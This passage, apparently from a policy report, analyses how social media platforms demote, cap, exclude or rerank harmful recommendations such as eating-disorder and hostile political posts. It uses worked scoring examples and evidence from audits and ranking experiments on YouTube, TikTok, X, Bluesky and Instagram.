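A platform usually demotes a post by multiplying its score by a number below 1. Under Twitter's 2023 weights, the post mocking political opponents scored 0.58 and the puppy post scored 0.235, so the puppy post ranks first only if the multiplier on the mocking post is below about 0.41 (0.235/0.58). Halving the mocking post's score to 0.29 would still leave it first. Applying both default reductions in X's 2025 code, for replies and for posts from outside the viewer's network, would also leave it first, at 0.33.

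A company that announces it has "reduced" a kind of post has therefore said little about what people will see, because the effect depends on the multiplier, the competing posts and the viewer. Demotion gives the least protection to the people most likely to respond. Someone who argues online every day might have an 8 percent chance of replying to the mocking post, rather than 2 percent. The post then scores 0.04 + 27 × 0.08 = 2.2, and a multiplier of 0.4 lowers that only to 0.88. The puppy post would rank higher only if the mocking post's multiplier were below 0.11.

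Demotion also fails when there are few alternatives, because it only reorders the candidates already retrieved. Suppose 30 videos match an insider term, 25 of them harmful, and the results page has 20 places. A multiplier of 0.01 moves the five harmless videos to the top, and 15 harmful ones fill the rest of the page. The same happens in a feed when nearly all the candidates resemble what the person watched yesterday. The platform then has to fetch candidates from a wider topic, as Google can when it runs out of good pages about bulimia, or show a shorter page.

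Multiplying a post's score by a fraction demotes the post only if the score is positive. If negative weights on predicted reports and "not interested" clicks bring the total to −0.10, multiplying by 0.4 raises it to −0.04, and the post moves up. Subtracting a penalty lowers the score whether it is positive or negative.

Demotion works well when labels are uncertain, because the penalty can grow with the classifier's confidence. If the platform multiplies each post's score by one minus the estimated probability that the post is harmful, the mocking post drops below the puppy post once that probability reaches about 60 percent. A post with a low estimated probability of harm loses little of its score.

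### Repetition limits

People complain about repetition even when the content is harmless. YouTube wrote in January 2019 that viewers were seeing endless cookie videos after watching one snickerdoodle recipe, and that it had begun drawing recommendations from a wider set of topics. A repetition limit makes this a rule by capping how much content of one kind a person gets in a given period.

Suppose someone's feed shows 40 videos a day and 18 are about depression, which is close to what the most engaged accounts received in the TikTok audit by Jamie and colleagues. A cap of one in ten would allow 4 of those videos and give the other 14 places to the best candidates on other subjects. Over a week, the number of videos about depression would fall from 126 to 28.

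To apply the rule, the platform needs to know what each video is about and how many the person has already had, but not why the person watched them. A nurse, a student and someone in serious trouble all get four, so the platform can't harm any of them by guessing their purpose wrongly. The cap also deals with the problem Cristiana Firullo described, in which individually acceptable videos form an unacceptable series. False alarms do fairly little harm, because a harmless video that the classifier miscounts merely competes for one of the four places.

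The cap is less robust to missed videos. If the classifier recognises 16 of the 18, the person gets the 4 that the cap allows plus the 2 that the classifier missed. If the creators use coded words and the classifier recognises only 9, the person gets at least 13.

It also matters which four get through. Suppose that 12 of the 18 videos are harmful and 6 are supportive.

| Rule for filling the places | Harmful | Supportive |
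|---|---|---|
| No cap | 12 | 6 |
| Cap, chosen at random | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| Cap, highest predicted engagement first | 4 | 0 |
| Cap, supportive videos first | 0 | 4 |

If the harmful videos have higher predicted engagement than the supportive ones, adding a cap without otherwise changing the ranking removes two thirds of the harmful videos and all of the supportive ones from the recommendations. The cap works much better if even a rough measure of quality is used to choose which of the videos it counts are recommended.

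The effect of a cap also depends on the period it covers and how narrowly it defines a topic. If the only limit is one video in ten, someone who watches 40 videos can get 4 on the topic and someone who watches 200 can get 20, so the heaviest users get the most. A limit of four a day still allows all four to appear in a row at midnight. Combining a daily limit with a maximum of one in any ten consecutive videos avoids both problems. If dieting, exercise and body comparison each have a separate cap of four a day, a person can still get 12 videos a day with much the same message.

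Someone who wants videos on the topic loses 14 a day under the cap. A person in recovery may have relied on those videos for company, and an author who posts only about the topic will lose some of their most faithful viewers. If the cap covers only recommendations, people can still search for the topic or follow the authors. That is a modest burden for someone who knows what to look for, but a larger one for someone who has only just found a name for what is wrong. The platform could lift the cap on request, but the woman who described a "toxic part" of her brain might make that request on her worst day. It would be safer to exempt only particular sources, such as recovery charities.

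### Exclusion from recommendation

Some videos shouldn't be recommended even once to people who haven't looked for them. A frank account of a suicide attempt, for example, may be valuable to someone who searches for it but shock someone who comes across it unexpectedly. Excluding such a video from recommendations keeps it out of suggested feeds and related-video panels but leaves it in search, on the author's page and usually in followers' feeds.

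High predicted engagement can outweigh demotion but not exclusion, so exclusion protects viewers who would still be recommended a demoted video. It also needs more accurate labels, because a video excluded by mistake can hardly reach strangers, however much they would like it. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026), a Knight-Georgetown Institute study, compares companies' European risk assessments with internal documents from American lawsuits. It reports that TikTok makes certain topics ineligible for the For You feed, along with anything posted by someone under 16.

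### YouTube's 2019 change

The best-known attempt to limit recommendation without removal began in January 2019, when YouTube said it would recommend fewer borderline videos and fewer that could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples were phony miracle cures, claims that the earth is flat and false claims about the attacks of 11 September 2001. The change would apply to less than 1 percent of the videos on the site. The affected videos would stay in search results, and YouTube could still recommend them to the channel's subscribers, so the measure fell between demotion and exclusion.

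YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* explains how the company chose the videos. Outside evaluators judged a sample using public guidelines. Each video received up to nine opinions, and doctors advised on medical treatments. YouTube then trained models on the evaluators' consensus and used them to review hundreds of thousands of hours of video a day.

YouTube at first reported that viewing of this material from recommendations had halved. In December 2019, after more than 30 changes, it reported a 70 percent drop. That figure covers US watch time from recommendations to people who did not subscribe to the channel, and compares four weeks in September and October with the period in January when the work began.

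A drop of that size is probably real, but total viewing of borderline videos may have fallen much less than 70 percent. The South China Morning Post pointed out at the time that YouTube had not said whether people clicked on these videos less often or what had happened outside the United States, and that many viewers subscribe to the channels that make them. If half of all viewing had come from recommendations to non-subscribers, and nothing else changed, the total would have fallen by 35 percent. If a fifth had, it would have fallen by 14 percent.

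The comparison also has no control group. YouTube could have left a random sample of users on the old system and compared them with everyone else, which would have separated the effect of its changes from the effect of the year's news. The count itself relied on YouTube's own judgment of which videos were borderline. If its models didn't flag a borderline video, YouTube may have neither demoted it nor counted it.

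YouTube extended the change to other English-speaking countries and then to markets such as Brazil, France and Germany. It later reported a drop in other markets but gave no figure. Browser data that Chen and colleagues collected in 2020 are consistent with the change having worked, since recommendations seldom led people to extreme channels they didn't subscribe to. But there are no comparable data from before 2019. A few people did most of the watching, and they tended to be subscribers, whom YouTube had exempted from the start.

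### Stricter defaults for minors

A default matters because few people change it. Chapman and Steinberg report that Meta correctly expected 99 percent of teenagers not to use an optional reminder to take a break. *Measuring Risk II* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) also gives low figures for parental controls. About 0.33 percent of Snap's teenage users were enrolled in its Family Center, and in 2022 as few as 15 percent of parents knew of Google's Family Link. Most of the documents behind these figures were made public by plaintiffs in lawsuits against the companies, which say they have not yet had a full chance to answer.

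Suppose a tool prevents 80 percent of harmful recommendations but only 1 percent of teenagers switch it on. Harmful recommendations to teenagers then fall by 0.8 percent. A default setting that is half as effective, but that 90 percent of teenagers leave on, cuts them by 36 percent.

The large platforms now set several such limits.

| Platform | Limits on what teenagers get | What outside tests found |
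|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Caps on repeated videos about bodies, fitness and intimidation; no autoplay by default | Fewer harmful recommendations in 2026 than in 2024 |
| TikTok | Age limits on some material; "dispersion" of sensitive topics, which isn't only for teenagers | Harmful videos in search and feeds of accounts with a stated age of 13 |
| Instagram | Teen accounts with stricter settings for sensitive material | In 2025, search suggestions that led to suicide and eating disorder material |

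YouTube's caps, announced in November 2023, are the clearest example of a repetition limit in use. A committee of outside advisers had helped YouTube define the kinds of videos that are harmless to watch once but may hurt some teenagers who watch many of them. *Building content recommendations to meet the unique needs of teens and tweens* lists three: videos that compare physical features and idealise some over others, videos that idealise particular fitness levels or body weights, and videos that show intimidation or fights without contact. YouTube later extended the caps to teenagers worldwide. It writes in *A decade of building for teens and families* (2026) that its system steps in to "break negative viewing loops".

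None of these accounts gives the size of the cap, the period it covers or its effect. Chapman and Steinberg looked for such evidence in the risk assessment Google filed in Europe in 2025 and found only a description of the safeguards. An internal YouTube document from 2024 still called recommendations of low-quality videos that normalise unhealthy beliefs one of the biggest challenges for teenagers' well-being. The reminders to take a break or go to bed are on by default, but YouTube's own teams wrote as recently as 2025 that they didn't know whether the reminders worked.

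### The 2026 retest of YouTube

The Center for Countering Digital Hate repeated its YouTube test in 2026, again with accounts for invented 13-year-old girls. In 2024, about one in three recommendations to its American account were harmful eating disorder videos. The share is now one in nine, according to the Center's *What I Wish I'd Never Seen*, which summarises the new report, *Up Next*. Citinewsroom's reprint of a BBC story, *YouTube still recommending eating disorder videos to teens, research finds* (2026), describes the British part, in which researchers opened 10 videos about dieting and body image and examined 100 recommendations. One in ten was harmful, down from one in four in the same test two years earlier.

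The fall is large, and it appeared in Britain, the United States and the European Union. Ten starting videos are too few to give a precise figure for any one country, but a similar result in three places is unlikely to be chance. A researcher at the group took this as a sign that regulation has an effect, since Britain's Online Safety Act began to protect children from such material in July 2025. That is possible, but the figures also fell in the United States, where the British law does not apply. YouTube may have made one change for everyone, for legal or other reasons.

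The retest is weaker evidence about YouTube's repetition limits. If the researchers again cleared the account's history after every video, a limit based on what a viewer has already seen would have had almost no history to use. The group's 2024 definition of "harmful" also covered videos that it judged to break YouTube's rules, which YouTube should remove however often anyone sees them. Better enforcement, or a smaller supply of such videos, would be a simpler explanation for the improvement. Google removed the videos in the new report once it knew of them, which suggests that some still get past its classifiers.

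To test a repetition limit, researchers would have to use accounts that keep their viewing history. They could give two sets of accounts the same viewing habits for a week, one set with a stated age of 15 and the other 25, and count how many body-comparison videos each received per day. If the limit works, the daily count should level off for the younger accounts and keep rising for the older ones.

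### TikTok's dispersion

TikTok limits repetition through what it calls dispersion. Its 2025 European risk assessment, as Chapman and Steinberg summarise it, lists extreme dieting and fitness that comes close to breaking the rules, nudity, and "mental health narratives" among the topics it spreads out. Yet in the audit by Jamie and colleagues, in January 2026, the classifier labelled about 45 percent of the videos that engaged accounts received as being about mental health. False positives account for some of that share, but not most of it. The assessment describes the European service, and TikTok may define the topic more narrowly than the researchers did. Even so, if TikTok had capped the topic at anywhere near one in ten videos, the effect should have been obvious in the audit.

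A more recent test by the campaign group behind the YouTube tests, now called the Center for Countering Digital Harm, points the same way. The group set up TikTok accounts for invented 13-year-old boys. Its *Protect Kids from Online Harm* reports that by the second hour, one in four recommended posts broke TikTok's own rules. When the researchers made the accounts behave as if the boys were growing more anxious about their bodies, recommendations about suicide and self-harm rose 19-fold. The page doesn't give the number of accounts or the level before the rise, so 19-fold could mean an increase from 1 post to 19 or from 10 to 190. In November the European Union told TikTok to change the feed, according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

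The lawsuits suggest one reason why limits may be weak. When TikTok developed screen-time tools, its leaders were willing to accept a 5 percent drop in time spent by minors and excessive users. The heaviest tenth of users aged 13 to 17 spent more than 242 minutes a day on the app, so 5 percent for them is at least 12 minutes. These documents concern screen-time tools, not dispersion. But an effective repetition limit also reduces viewing, because it replaces videos the person would have watched with videos they are less likely to watch. A company that will accept only a certain loss of viewing can therefore limit repetition only so far.

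Age-based limits protect only users whose accounts list roughly the right age. They also treat a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old alike unless the platform draws finer distinctions. For material that also hurts adults, such as diet videos shown to people with eating disorders, a platform could apply the same repetition limit to everyone.

### Sensitive searches

Someone who searches has asked for something, so the platform can't simply show them another topic. It has at least six ways to respond, which interfere with the search to different degrees.

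| Response | What the searcher gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Remove suggested searches | The results, without prompts towards others | Helpful prompts may go too |
| Keep the search out of the feed | The results, and no more of them tomorrow | Someone who wants more has to search again |
| Add a helpline panel | The results, with a number to call above them | The results stay as they were |
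| Put trusted sources first | The same results in a better order | Rare terms may have no trusted sources |
| Show a warning page | The results after an extra step | May put off someone seeking help |
| Block the search | No results | People try another spelling |

Removing search suggestions restricts people least, because they can still type any query. A platform could keep a short list of suggestions that human reviewers have checked, such as "help for a friend", and drop those it derives from other users' behaviour.

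A platform can answer a query and then leave it out of the history that the feed uses, which suits anyone who wanted an answer only once. It would also have to leave out the viewing of the results, which may affect the feed more than the search does. YouTube has known for years how easily recommendations can depart from what a user searched for. According to court files reported by Chapman and Steinberg, one of its senior engineers wrote that maximising watch time had meant "essentially ignoring the initial intention the user had".

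Like a repetition limit, this measure applies equally to the ill person, the parent and the student. It won't help someone who goes on to watch related videos in the feed, unless the platform also limits repetition.

Helpline panels are visible and cheap, which may be why they are common. *YouTube has limited eating disorder videos, but there's more work to do* (Gutelle, 2026) reports that YouTube now shows them for searches such as "ed inspo", "edtok" and "ed wieiad" ("what I eat in a day"), which extends them beyond medical terms to some of the community's own vocabulary. They work less well on videos. In the British retest, none of the harmful videos that YouTube recommended had a panel, although some diet and body-image videos that the researchers considered safe did. If panels depend on YouTube's systems detecting harmful videos, they will be missing from the ones those systems fail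 to detect. YouTube would do better to attach panels to all videos on the topic, since an unnecessary panel does almost no harm.

A panel also leaves the results below it unchanged, but a platform can reorder them. Since 2017, YouTube has put what it calls authoritative sources first for news and information, both in search and in the recommendations beside a video. It reasoned that relevance and popularity are good guides to music, while for news and science the quality of the information matters "much more than engagement". In 2019 it reported that 93 percent of the top ten results for searches like "Brexit" came from channels it rated highly. When a teenager searches for depression or eating disorders, YouTube now shows videos that experts have made or chosen. In the invented example of a thousand searches, ranking this way would put the supportive item above the harmful one for everybody,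 whatever the click rates.

Warning pages and blocks are the strongest responses, and they suit a narrower range of search terms. A warning gives someone in a crisis a moment to reconsider, which could matter a lot when the search is about methods, but when the search is for the name of an illness, it mostly implies to patients and parents that they have done something suspicious. A block makes sense when nearly every result is dangerous and the platform has nothing better to offer, though the empty page should still include a helpline.

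Blocking a search also does not stop the feed from recommending the same kind of material. Little (2026) found in *TikTok threw my account down a pro-eating disorder rabbit hole* that the feed kept recommending such material to a test account after TikTok blocked searches for #SkinnyTok. People who had never heard of the hashtag could still receive the videos, and a worried parent could no longer search for it to see what they were.

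### The charge of hidden censorship

Creators can tell when a platform has removed their video. If the platform demotes it instead, they see only that fewer people are watching, which could also be because the video is dull. Critics therefore call demotion censorship by stealth. NewsBusters, a conservative American site that criticises the media, argued in *YouTube Made 30 Changes to Lower 'Borderline' Video Views by 70 Percent* (2019) that YouTube could not call itself an open platform while suppressing videos that broke none of its rules.

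Any ranking puts some videos below others, and a platform that ranked purely by engagement would also be choosing what people see. An author whose video is ranked lower because of a harm score has no more right to the higher place than one whose video is ranked lower because of a low predicted watch time. The video stays on the platform, and people who want it can find it.

But that reply doesn't answer the complaint about secrecy. Authors have a much harder time knowing in advance what counts as "close to breaking a rule" than what a rule forbids, and a company could stretch the category to cover opinions that it or a government dislikes without outsiders being able to prove it. This is a bigger worry for political videos than for videos about eating disorders, where few people would object to a hospital ranking above an anonymous diet account. YouTube named CNN, Fox News and the Guardian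 among the sources it favours for news. Favouring them also gave large, established organisations an advantage over their small critics, some of whom will have been right.

Notifying authors would address much of the complaint. A platform that scores every post anew for each viewer can't notify the author each time a post drops in the ranking, but it can do so when it attaches a lasting label, such as "borderline" or "not eligible for recommendation", and say which part of which policy led to it. Repetition limits don't need such a notice, because applying them doesn't involve judging the individual video.

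Appeals let authors correct some mistakes. In the earlier example, a classifier flagged 585 videos, of which 495 were harmless. Suppose a fifth of the authors appeal and reviewers decide nine cases in ten correctly. They restore 89 of the harmless videos and wrongly restore about 2 of the harmful ones. More than 400 harmless videos remain demoted. The platform gains more if it studies the successful appeals for a pattern, such as a classifier that keeps flagging recovery videos, and corrects the classifier for everyone. Authors can appeal only if they are told about the demotion. Without appeals, there would be no way to find out how many mistakes there were, even if each one did little harm, which is the main argument for demotion.

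Published criteria allow outsiders to dispute the standard itself. YouTube's evaluators work from public guidelines, which is a safeguard, but an author cannot learn from them how a model trained on the evaluators' opinions has scored a particular video. A platform could also publish how many videos it has demoted in each category, how many authors appealed and how many won. Publishing the exact threshold would help people who want to stay just below it, so there is a case for keeping it private and letting independent auditors check it.

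Viewers also have an interest in being told when a topic is limited. Someone whose feed suddenly has less about depression may think that others have stopped talking about it. The app could show a short message that it is limiting the topic in recommendations, with a link to search for people who still want those videos.

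## Changing what the ranking rewards and letting users say what they want

Demotion and repetition limits correct a ranking after the engagement formula has scored each post, so the platform has to keep correcting the ranking as long as the formula favours the same kinds of post. The platform can instead change what the score rewards, by adding something other than engagement to the formula or by asking people what they want to see.

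Most proposals keep the engagement terms and add another:

score = Σ *wₖpₖ* + *vq*

Here *q* measures something that engagement misses, and *v* is its weight. There are several candidates for *q*.

| What *q* measures | How the platform obtains it |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | A model predicts how the viewer would answer a survey about the post |
| Quality | Experts rate sources, or a classifier rates the text |
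| Agreement across a divide | Raters or a model judge whether people who usually disagree would both approve |
| Dominance by one author (with a negative *v*) | The system counts how often the author has posted that day |

### Satisfaction and bridging

To predict satisfaction, a platform asks a small sample of viewers something like "Was this post worth your time?" and trains a model on the answers. Suppose the model gives the puppy picture a 60 percent chance of a yes and the post mocking political opponents a 20 percent chance. Under Twitter's 2023 weights, the two posts scored 0.235 and 0.58. If the platform multiplies the chance of a yes by a weight *v* and adds the result to each score, the puppy picture comes first when *v* is greater than 0.345/0.4, or about 0.86. For the person who argues online every day, the mocking post scored 2.2, so *v* would have to be greater than 4.9.

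The main difficulty is that survey answers are sparse. Someone who sees 150 posts a day and answers one question a week has rated about one post in a thousand. The model has to predict the other ratings from the answers of people with similar histories, so its predictions will be worst for someone who behaves like other users but wants something different. It would again predict much the same ratings for the nurse and the person in trouble.

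One-sided posts may also satisfy people. When Milli and colleagues reordered tweets by stated preference, anger fell largely because tweets from political opponents dropped out. Bridging-based ranking tries to avoid this by rewarding posts that people on both sides of a divide approve of.

The best-known example is Community Notes on X, in which users write notes to correct misleading posts and other users rate the notes. Wojcik and colleagues (2022) describe the method in *Birdwatch*, named after the original version. The model predicts user *u*'s rating of note *n*, on a scale from 0 (unhelpful) to 1 (helpful), as

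rating = μ + *iᵤ* + *iₙ* + *fᵤfₙ*

The first term is the overall average, and *iᵤ* adjusts for how generous or strict the user is. The product *fᵤfₙ* measures agreement between the user's viewpoint and the note's. The term *iₙ* is the note's remaining appeal after the model has accounted for viewpoint. In the version the paper describes, a note needed an *iₙ* of at least 0.40 to count as helpful.

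Suppose 80 of 100 raters lean one way (*f* = 1) and 20 lean the other way (*f* = −1), with μ at 0.2 and every *iᵤ* at zero. Everyone in the majority rates note A helpful, and everyone in the minority rates it unhelpful. Each group's ratings of note B average 0.7.

| | Majority's rating | Minority's rating | Plain average | *iₙ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Note B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

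A has the higher average, but only B passes. The real calculation also includes a penalty that keeps the estimates small, which makes it harder for a note with few ratings to pass. A feed can use the same idea by predicting how much each side would approve of a post and ranking on those predictions, without waiting for anyone to rate it.

### A redesigned feed on Bluesky

Bluesky, a social network similar to X, lets outsiders build feeds for its users, so researchers can test a ranking without the company's cooperation. In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (Brady, Doyle and colleagues, 2026), researchers randomly assigned 2,000 American users to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, and another showed the newest posts first. The third, which the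 researchers call "diversified extremity", was meant to reduce the influence of the most extreme users.

The third feed ranked non-political posts by predicted engagement alone. For posts about politics or social issues, the researchers adjusted the ranking with

*α*P(toxic) + *β*P(constructive) + *γS*

P(toxic) is the estimated probability that readers would find the post rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. P(constructive) is the probability that they would find it specific or well reasoned. *S* is 1 if the author has posted more than five times in 24 hours, which about 1 percent of users do, and 0 otherwise. The count resets daily.

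Such an adjustment can be mild. A pilot version multiplied the natural logarithm of a post's likes by a weighted average of 0.965 for toxicity and 1.02 for constructiveness. A purely toxic post with 1,000 likes scored 0.965 × 6.91, or 6.67, and a purely constructive post needed about 690 likes to match it. In the pilot's top 250 posts, 2.8 percent were toxic, compared with 4.3 percent when the researchers ranked by likes alone, a difference of only three or four posts.

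In the experiment, the engagement feed contained about 37 percent more moral outrage and political content than the newest-first feed before the election, and nearly 80 percent more after it, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) gives a lower figure of 57.3 percent for political posts after the election. The redesigned feed had less outrage and toxicity than the engagement feed in both periods, and after the election its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more.

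The formula penalises toxic political posts directly, although Brady told Kellogg Insight that the team made no "top-down decision about content itself" and only reduced the influence of extreme users. Some of the fall in toxicity therefore came from that penalty, and the experiment can't show how much came from limiting prolific authors.

Participants on all three feeds posted, liked and shared at similar rates, and hardly any engaged with toxic posts. A few enthusiastic users can therefore determine what an engagement-based feed shows everyone else, much as a minority of searchers did in the example of a thousand searches.

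Weekly logins didn't differ detectably between the redesigned feed and the engagement feed. This is weak evidence that people would stay, because Brady and colleagues required participants to log in twice a day. The estimates were also too imprecise to reliably detect a change of two or three logins a week. The finding on enjoyment is more informative, though Bluesky's users lean left, and many may have found any feed unpleasant after that election.

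### Five rankings on three platforms

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and longer experiment. They held a competition for feed designs that might improve relations between political opponents, chose three entries and added two designs of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension changed the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 Americans, except for a control group that kept the platforms' own rankings.

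The main outcome was affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party's supporters than towards the other party's. The table gives the effect of each ranking in standard deviations.

| Ranking | What it did | Effect on polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts that classifiers rated as compassionate, curious or reasoned | Not detectable |
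| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same and moved down insults, moral outrage and similar posts | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives take unexpected positions | Not detectable |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected average Republicans and Democrats both to value | Not detectable |
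| Add News | Inserted articles from 95 credible news sources on topics the person followed | −0.044 |

Across all five rankings, polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. As part of this, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other party narrowed by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, partly because they felt cooler towards their own. American polarization has risen by about 0.6 points a year, so the effect reverses about two and a half years of that increase. The effect is still small, and the experiment was not large enough to tell which of the five rankings works best. It didn't detect an effect for Diverse Approval, but the estimate pointed in the same direction as the others, so this result doesn't show that bridging fails.

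The effect might be larger if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, because the extension worked only on desktop computers and participants still saw posts written for the old ranking. If authors adapted to the new one, their posts might improve. But they might also learn to satisfy the classifiers without being any more constructive. Stray and colleagues had to drop a classifier for "nuance" because it mostly picked out long comments, and authors would have written longer comments if a platform had rewarded it.

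Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. The Add News and Challenging Stereotypes rankings accounted for most of this decline. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that this was because the team had no chance to refine the rankings with users first, or because more news about the other side is "just kind of a downer". The ranking that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones reduced polarization without detectably worsening participants' experiences, which makes it the more promising of the two rankings with a clear effect.

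### Moving hostile posts down on X

An earlier experiment on X changed only the position of hostile political posts. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans for it in the summer of 2024 and described it in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). The final version, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, appeared in Science in November 2025.

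A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it had at least four. After three days of ordinary use, they moved hostile posts far down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others. The changes lasted a week, and each group had its own control group.

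| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts seen, compared with control | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party (0–100) | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger while using the feed (0–100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while using the feed (0–100) | −3.7 | +4.4 |

Because the researchers assigned the feeds at random, this is good evidence that the posts themselves affect how people feel. The warmth effects are imprecise, though, and the increase of 2.1 degrees could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1. Removing nearly all hostile posts had about as large an effect as adding a quarter more, which is a little odd, but with such wide ranges the true effects may differ considerably. The changes in anger and sadness were no longer detectable in the survey after the experiment.

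### How much carries over to self-harm and eating disorders

All three experiments were mainly about political hostility, and none selected participants for having an eating disorder or a history of self-harm. They show that outsiders can build a different ranking and that people will use it. Whether the same formulas would protect someone who is ill depends on what each formula measures.

A bridging score based on politics would do little to limit posts that worsen eating disorders, because Republicans and Democrats may like the same diet video equally well, and the score could even promote it. A platform could try to bridge a more relevant divide, for instance by requiring approval from both people in recovery and general viewers. But it would need to know who is in recovery, which is sensitive information, and people in recovery disagree about which posts help.

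A penalty for prolific authors transfers even less well. Someone who posts one meal diary a day would never reach the Bluesky limit of five, while a volunteer answering desperate people on a recovery forum might exceed it within an hour.

Average satisfaction can also hide a small group's responses. Suppose 1 percent of a diet video's viewers have an eating disorder, and only 5 percent of them would call the video worth their time, compared with 70 percent of other viewers. The overall figure would be 69.35 percent, so the group's responses would hardly affect the video's ranking. The platform would have to predict satisfaction separately for the people at risk, but it has the fewest answers from them.

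Quality signals seem the most transferable, because they don't require the platform to know who is watching. The obvious counterpart to Add News is a feed that inserts videos from health services and experienced recovery groups. If people found these additions dull or depressing, the feed would face the same problem as Add News. The videos would also need to be chosen carefully, because many well-meant recovery posts contain calorie counts or photographs from the author's illness.

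Removing unpleasant posts may also worsen mental health. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) used an extension to hide toxic posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks. Among 664 participants, those with filtered feeds ended up with 0.15 standard deviations more symptoms of anxiety and depression than the control groups. The share with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding a similar number of harmless posts at random had no such effect.

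The most likely explanation in the data is loneliness, which rose by 0.34 standard deviations. The harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers, and almost absent among those who mainly used Reddit, where people connect more over topics than friendships. Hiding a friend's angry posts also means seeing less of that friend. Some of the British adults who used self-harm forums gave a similar reason for not muting people they worried about.

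This was one experiment on rude and insulting posts, so we can't infer from it that people with eating disorders benefit from weight-loss videos. Stray and colleagues, who mostly reordered or replaced posts, found no effect on well-being. Still, a platform that redesigns its ranking to protect mental health should measure symptoms and loneliness, not just the number of harmful posts it shows. It may also need to treat a friend's post differently from a stranger's.

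### Buttons that say "not interested"

A platform can avoid some of this guesswork by letting people say what they want. The most common control is a button for rejecting a recommendation. The best-known test of such buttons is Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* (2022), which studied YouTube. Mozilla recruited 22,722 volunteers who installed a browser extension that added a "stop recommending" button to videos. Depending on the volunteer's group, pressing the button sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback or, for the control group, none. Researchers then compared the groups by how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the rejected ones.

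| Feedback sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

YouTube replied that its controls deliberately don't filter out whole topics. That is defensible for political views, since viewers might otherwise never see opposing ones, but it serves people poorly when they reject a weight-loss video because such videos make them ill.

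Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024) reached a more favourable result in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*. Their automated accounts first watched many videos on one topic and then tried to stop YouTube from recommending it. Repeatedly pressing "not interested" removed 88 percent of the recommendations on that topic from the home page, though nothing the accounts did had much effect on the suggestions beside a video.

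The two results are compatible. Mozilla's volunteers pressed the button when they felt like it and went on watching whatever they liked, while the automated accounts pressed it repeatedly without sending conflicting signals. The button can therefore work for someone who is persistent and consistent. The women with eating disorders who pressed it and then opened the same accounts didn't use it that way, at least on their bad days. Many people also never try the button, and 44 percent of the 300 American adults in a survey that accompanied the automated tests didn't know it existed.

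These tests are several years old, and YouTube has since changed its system. But the weakness they revealed is common to any ranking that treats the button as another engagement signal. Pressing the button helps the model predict what the person will reject, but it doesn't block any videos. If the person then watches two similar videos, the model learns from those too.

A platform could instead treat a press of the button as an instruction. After someone rejects a weight-loss video, the app could ask whether they mean this video, this author or the whole topic, and apply the answer as a filter for a month. The filter would still miss videos the classifier fails to recognise, but later clicks wouldn't cancel it.

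More recent tests give little reason to think that controls now work reliably. Fairplay's researchers tested 47 safety tools that Instagram had announced for teenagers and judged in their 2025 report that 30 were largely ineffective or no longer existed. That count includes automatic protections as well as user controls, and Fairplay, a campaign group, chose the standard for judging them.

### Resets, topic settings and feeds without profiling

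Other controls change more of the feed at once.

| Control | What it changes | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Reset | The history behind the recommendations | The person's habits and, usually, the accounts they follow |
| Topic settings | How often broad subjects appear | Subjects that are not on the list |
| Word filters | Posts that contain a chosen word | Posts that use slang or show the subject without naming it |
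| Feed without profiling | The use of personal history in ranking | Followed accounts, or whatever is popular |

TikTok and Instagram both let users reset their recommendations. This helps someone whose interests have changed, such as a person who has recovered and no longer wants the feed they built up while ill, but it does less for someone whose viewing hasn't changed. In the TikTok audit by Jamie and colleagues, new accounts' viewing shaped their feeds within days. A freshly reset account is much like a new one, so a person who resets their feed during a relapse could have a similar feed again within a week.

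Topic settings are useful only if they are specific enough. TikTok's sliders cover broad subjects such as travel, nature and sport, so someone who wants football without body comparison can't express that with the sport slider. Word filters are more precise, and TikTok began using AI in 2025 to extend them to synonyms, which should help with disguised spellings. But the person has to think of the words first, and typing a list of everything that triggers them may be painful.

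A feed without profiling, which European law requires the largest platforms to offer, is the least precise of these controls. On Bluesky, the newest-first feed matched the mix of posts people were writing more closely than the other two feeds did. Such a feed may be a great improvement for someone who follows friends and a few recovery accounts, but it does much less for someone who already follows dozens of diet accounts, perhaps because of past recommendations.

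The feed also depends on the kind of app. A TikTok user who follows nobody needs some other source of videos. Showing what is popular in the country stops the feed from using personal history, but other people's engagement still affects it, and a lawful but harmful video can be popular.

### Requests in plain language

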